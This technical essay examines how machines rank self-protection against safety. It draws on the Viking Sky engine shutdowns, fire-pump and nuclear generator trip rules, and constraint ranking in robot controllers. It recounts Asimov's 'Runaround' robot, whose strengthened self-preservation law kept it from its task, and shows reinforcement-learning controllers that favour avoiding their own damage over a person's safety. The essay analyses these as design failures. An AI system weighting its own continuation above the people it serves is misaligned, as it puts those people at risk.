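The ship was 228 metres long and had been drifting at about 4 knots, or 2 metres per second, so it would have covered the last ship's length in less than two minutes. The first helicopter arrived about an hour after the blackout and the first tug after three hours, both too late to have prevented a grounding.

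The low-level alarm for engine 4's oil tank had sounded four times that morning, and each time the engineer on watch had acknowledged it without adding oil. The engineers no longer trusted the remote gauges, and over the years the crew had lowered the levels at which the alarms sounded, probably to have fewer of them. Pilots react to the same problem when they switch off a collision avoidance system because it interrupts them too often.

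### Would an override have helped?

An override lets the crew keep an engine running when its protection system would shut it down. The investigators' account of the recovery does not mention an override for low oil pressure, so it is unclear whether the *Viking Sky* had one. Seafarers disagreed about overrides in *Cruise ship Viking Sky in problem*, a gCaptain forum discussion. One said they had been able to override the low-oil-pressure shutdown on every system they had sailed with. Another feared that an override would have left the ship close to the coast with ruined engines.

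The second worry is reasonable. According to the engine manufacturer, MAN, even brief exposure of the suction pipe to air can severely damage an engine. The investigators' list of damage to the ship includes no engines, and all three ran again that day. The ship also needed power for many hours. Engine 2 was the largest of the three and the first to restart, so destroying it to stay under way a little longer could have made the outcome much worse. The trips probably helped save the ship, though this is easier to say in hindsight. If the engineers had taken two minutes longer, the ship might have run aground with its engines undamaged.

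The engineers needed a correct diagnosis more than an override. The best argument for an override is that oil may have flowed back to the suction pipe between rolls, so an engine could have kept running while the engineers filled its tank. But even without an override, engine 1 ran for the 13 minutes between the first shutdowns and the blackout. In that time the transfer pump, which could move 10 cubic metres an hour, could have added about 2 cubic metres to one tank. The engineers' screens already showed that low oil pressure had caused the shutdowns, but the engineers concentrated on restarting the engines. After the blackout they faced about 1,000 alarms in ten seconds, and they had never practised a recovery without a standby generator.

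A better design might treat the last running engine differently. Each protection system responded to the oil pressure in its own engine, so the shutdown that caused the blackout followed the same rule as the shutdowns that left another engine running. The danger of losing power depends on where the ship is. The liner *Queen Mary 2* lost all propulsion for nearly an hour in 2010 and drifted safely in open sea. The cargo ship *El Faro* lost propulsion in a hurricane in 2015, probably because its list exposed the oil suction pipe to air, and all 33 people on board died. An engineer could let the last engine keep running at reduced load when the ship is near a coast, but would have to know how long the engine could survive.

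The crew did work around another protective limit. Once power was back, the propellers sometimes rose out of the water, which could let the motors spin fast enough to trip. The chief engineer controlled the motors by hand to prevent this, while an electrician stood by to reset any trips. This was practical because, unlike an engine that lacks oil, a motor that trips on overspeed needs only a reset.

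### The dispute about the ship's design

The Norwegian Maritime Authority, which regulates Norwegian ships, agrees that the oil level was too low but rejects two of the investigators' conclusions. The first is that the oil tanks violated SOLAS, the international safety convention, which requires engines to keep working while a ship rolls 22.5 degrees and pitches 7.5 degrees. Three separate simulations, including one by the shipyard, showed that the suction pipes could draw in air within those angles. The Maritime Authority still considers the tanks compliant and says the ships have had no loss of oil pressure since their crews began keeping more oil in the tanks.

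That record is good evidence about ordinary storms, but the ships may never have reached the angles in the rule, so it is weak evidence about those. The shipyard calls such angles unrealistic for a cruise ship of this size. The Viking Sky was rolling only about 10 degrees when the first engine shut down. In a simulation of that motion with the tanks filled to the highest level MAN recommends, the pipe stayed about 20 centimetres below the oil's surface. More oil would therefore probably have prevented this accident, whether or not the tanks comply with the rule.

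The other disagreement is about the engine that was out of service. Under the Safe Return to Port rules, either of the ship's two engine rooms must be able to bring it home if fire or flooding disables the other. With one engine out of service, one of the rooms could not do this, so the investigators conclude that the ship should have stayed in Tromsø. The Maritime Authority replies that this argument does not apply because the oil was low in all four tanks, so a fourth engine would probably have failed too. The investigators accept that a fourth engine might not have prevented this blackout. But without it, the ship would still have lacked the required power after a fire in the other engine room.

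The regulator's early finding also looks weaker now. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Viking Sky*, a press release from soon after the accident, said that the oil was low but within set limits when the ship entered the dangerous waters, and that the level alarms had not yet sounded. Investigators later found the four alarms from that morning. The crew had also lowered the alarm levels, so being within limits was little evidence that the ship had enough oil.

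### Machines that may run to destruction

Designers of some emergency equipment, such as a building's fire pump, accept that it may be destroyed in use. An ordinary electric motor has overload protection that trips at around 115 to 125 percent of its rated current. Article 695 of the US National Electrical Code forbids automatic overload protection on a fire pump's power circuit and requires only short-circuit protection. NFPA 20, the US standard for fire pumps, sets the pump controller's overcurrent protection at no less than 300 percent of the motor's rated current. An overheating motor can therefore keep driving the pump until it burns out.

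The controller must still cut the power after 8 to 20 seconds if the motor stalls. A stalled motor pumps no water, so letting it burn would gain nothing, and a short circuit can start another fire.

NFPA 20 also covers pumps with diesel engines, and its response to low oil pressure is the opposite of the *Viking Sky*'s. When the engine is running because of a fire, low oil pressure sets off an alarm but does not stop the engine, as it would during a test. The engine stops in both cases if it overspeeds, because it could break apart within seconds.

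Nuclear power stations have emergency diesel generators to run the cooling pumps if the grid fails. Regulatory Guide 1.9 (revision 4, 2007), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), keeps two automatic shutdowns, or trips, active during an accident. One responds to overspeed, and the other to a difference between the currents entering and leaving the generator's windings, which indicates a short circuit inside it. In either case, a generator that kept running would be dangerous and would soon stop producing power.

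The guide gives designers two options for all other trips. They can bypass a trip during an accident if the operators would have enough time to respond to the fault, and the control room still gets an alarm. Or they can keep the trip but require at least two measurements to agree, so that one faulty sensor cannot stop the generator.

The NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse reactors allow a plant to keep the low-oil-pressure trip in an accident. The rule for fire pumps is different, but a nuclear plant may need its generators for days, so a generator that stops and restarts after a repair can be more useful than one that runs for a few more minutes and seizes. The *Viking Sky*'s situation was closer to a nuclear plant's than to a fire pump's. But requiring two sensors to agree before a shutdown would not have kept its engines running, because the oil pressure really had fallen.

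### Physical limits and protective limits

A physical limit is the most a machine can do, such as the strongest force its brakes can produce. No ranking can change it. A protective limit is stricter, and a designer chooses it to prevent damage or wear. Both often appear in a controller as the same kind of inequality, for example

−u_max ≤ u ≤ u_max

and the solver treats them identically.

Suppose a robot is moving at 2 metres per second towards a person 0.6 metres away. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second squared, enough to stop it in 0.4 metres. But to protect the gearbox, an engineer has set the braking limit, u_max, to 2.5. The robot now needs 0.8 metres to stop, so it hits the person at 1 metre per second. If the constraint that protects the person has slack and the braking limit does not, the program finds a solution and reports no error. Protecting the gearbox has taken priority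 over protecting the person, though nobody decided that it should, as happened with comfort in the cruise control example.

The section on robot arms recommended making only the actuator limits hard and ranking the constraints that protect the person next, with slack. Limits that protect the machine should usually rank below those constraints and above the task, also with slack.

The fire pump and nuclear rules suggest when a limit that protects the machine should stay near the top of the priority order. If braking at 5 metres per second squared would break the gearbox at once and leave the robot rolling freely, braking that hard would not help the person, so the controller should keep the limit for the person's sake. A limit that only prevents wear, or damage that comes after the danger has passed, should rank below the person's safety.

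The ranking can also fail because many protective limits are outside the main controller. A motor's own electronics may cut its current when it gets hot, whatever the main controller commands. On the *Viking Sky*, the manufacturer built the engines to shut down when oil pressure was critically low, and the ship's classification society, Lloyd's Register, required this. Both choices were reasonable for a single engine, but when the ship's oil was low, they put protecting the last engine ahead of propulsion, however close the rocks were. An engineer who ranks a controller's constraints therefore also needs a list of every trip in the components below it.

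### Asimov's third law and its revision

Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) contains the best-known ranking of a machine's survival against its other duties. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others.

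The plot depends on the laws having weights, although they look strictly ranked. On Mercury, two men send a robot to fetch selenium, which they need to survive. They give the order casually, so the second law acts weakly. The robot was expensive, so its makers had strengthened the third law, which gave its survival more weight than anyone intended. Because there is danger near the selenium pool, the robot circles it at the distance where the two laws balance. It stops only when one of the men puts himself in danger and the first law takes over. Under a strict ranking, the robot would have gone to the pool despite the danger.

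Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, propose replacing Asimov's laws with ones that put the main responsibility on people. Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people in ways that suit their roles. The third lets a robot protect itself only if control passes smoothly to someone else and the first two laws are respected.

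The condition about passing on control fits the *Viking Sky* better than Asimov's ranking does. The automatic shutdowns protected the engines but left the engineers with a blacked-out ship and many alarms. The engines needed resets in two places and kept shutting down until the oil pressure recovered. A system that met the condition might have identified the shared cause at the first shutdown and told the engineers to add oil before the last engine stopped. It would not have needed to judge whether an engine is worth more than a ship. But handing over control smoothly takes time, and there may be none when a robot is about to hit someone.

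### Damage penalties in learned controllers

Engineers who train a controller by reinforcement learning often penalise damage, because robots are expensive and a broken one cannot do its work. *SafeFall* (2025), for example, describes a controller for humanoid robots that takes over when a fall is unavoidable. Its training reward accounts for which parts are fragile, so the robot learns to shield its head and hands. This is sensible in an empty laboratory, but near people the reward also needs a term for anyone the robot might fall on, and the size of that term matters.

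Suppose contact with a person costs 1,000 points and damage to the robot costs 50. The robot has two options:

- It can throw itself against a wall, which certainly damages it and leaves a 3 percent risk of contact. The expected cost is 50 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 80.
- It can swerve, which avoids damage but carries a 7 percent risk of contact. The expected cost is 0.07 × 1,000 = 70.

The controller swerves to save the robot, which more than doubles the risk to the person, even though the penalty for contact is twenty times the penalty for damage. Accepting the damage would lower the risk by 4 percentage points, so the controller would accept it only if the penalty for contact were more than 50/0.04, or 1,250 points. As with the weights in driving, a penalty that looks large may still be too small for a particular situation.

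Deleting the damage penalty may not solve this. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per second for its task, and training discounts each additional second by 2 percent. Its future reward is worth about 1/0.02, or 50 points. If damage ends the run, the robot loses those 50 points, so the controller learns to avoid damage as if it carried a 50-point penalty.

A constraint or a strict order can change the choice:

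| Rule | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Weighted costs of 1,000 and 50 | Swerves |
| At most 10 percent contact risk each time | Swerves |
| At most 5 percent contact risk each time | Accepts the damage |
| At most 5 percent contact risk on average | Swerves half the time |
| At most 2 percent contact risk each time | Has no solution |
| Lowest contact risk first, then least damage | Accepts the damage |

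Limits on the average are the usual form in constrained reinforcement learning, where a policy maximises its reward while keeping the expected value of another quantity below a limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) is a well-known method of this kind. Under an average limit, a robot that faces the same choice many times can swerve half the time and hit the wall the rest. Its average risk is then exactly 5 percent, and it suffers half the damage it would if it always hit the wall. But each person in front of the robot when it swerves faces a 7 percent risk.

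Many of these methods enforce the limit by adjusting the weight on contact during training, raising it while the average risk is above the limit and lowering it while the risk is below. In this example the correct weight is 1,250, at which the two options score the same. The engineer therefore doesn't have to guess the weight, but someone still has to choose the limit.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes ways to train policies that follow a strict order of goals. One method keeps only the actions whose value for the first goal is within a set tolerance of the best, then uses the next goal to choose among them. The robot would accept the damage if the tolerance were 1 percentage point of contact risk. At 5 points, both options would pass and it would swerve, so a tolerance that is too loose can let the second goal override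 the first.

Without any tolerance, tiny differences in risk would decide the choice, as they do in rulebooks without thresholds. A learned controller could not estimate such differences reliably. Telling a 3 percent risk from a 7 percent risk takes about 240 trials of each option for the difference to be twice its standard error. Telling 3.0 from 3.1 percent takes about 240,000. A controller that applied a strict order to learned estimates would often sacrifice robots because of random error.

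Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, criticise earlier training methods for lacking theoretical guarantees and for sometimes producing policies that never reach their goal. They propose changes to address these problems, but ranking the goals still does not guarantee safety.

For a robot near people, limiting contact risk in every encounter is a better starting point than weighing a damage penalty against contact. If no action meets the limit, the controller should take the action with the lowest contact risk, regardless of damage. Differences in that risk that are too small to measure should not count.

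Even under a strict order that puts people before machines, protecting a robot from damage may also protect people. Suppose that losing the robot in the example would leave another person unprotected and add a 5 percent risk of injury. Hitting the wall would then carry a total risk of about 8 percent, compared with 7 percent for swerving, so a controller that puts people first would swerve. The passengers on the *Viking Sky* likewise depended on its engines for their safety. A designer should therefore include any harm to people from losing a machine in the risk to people, and count only the repair bill as damage.
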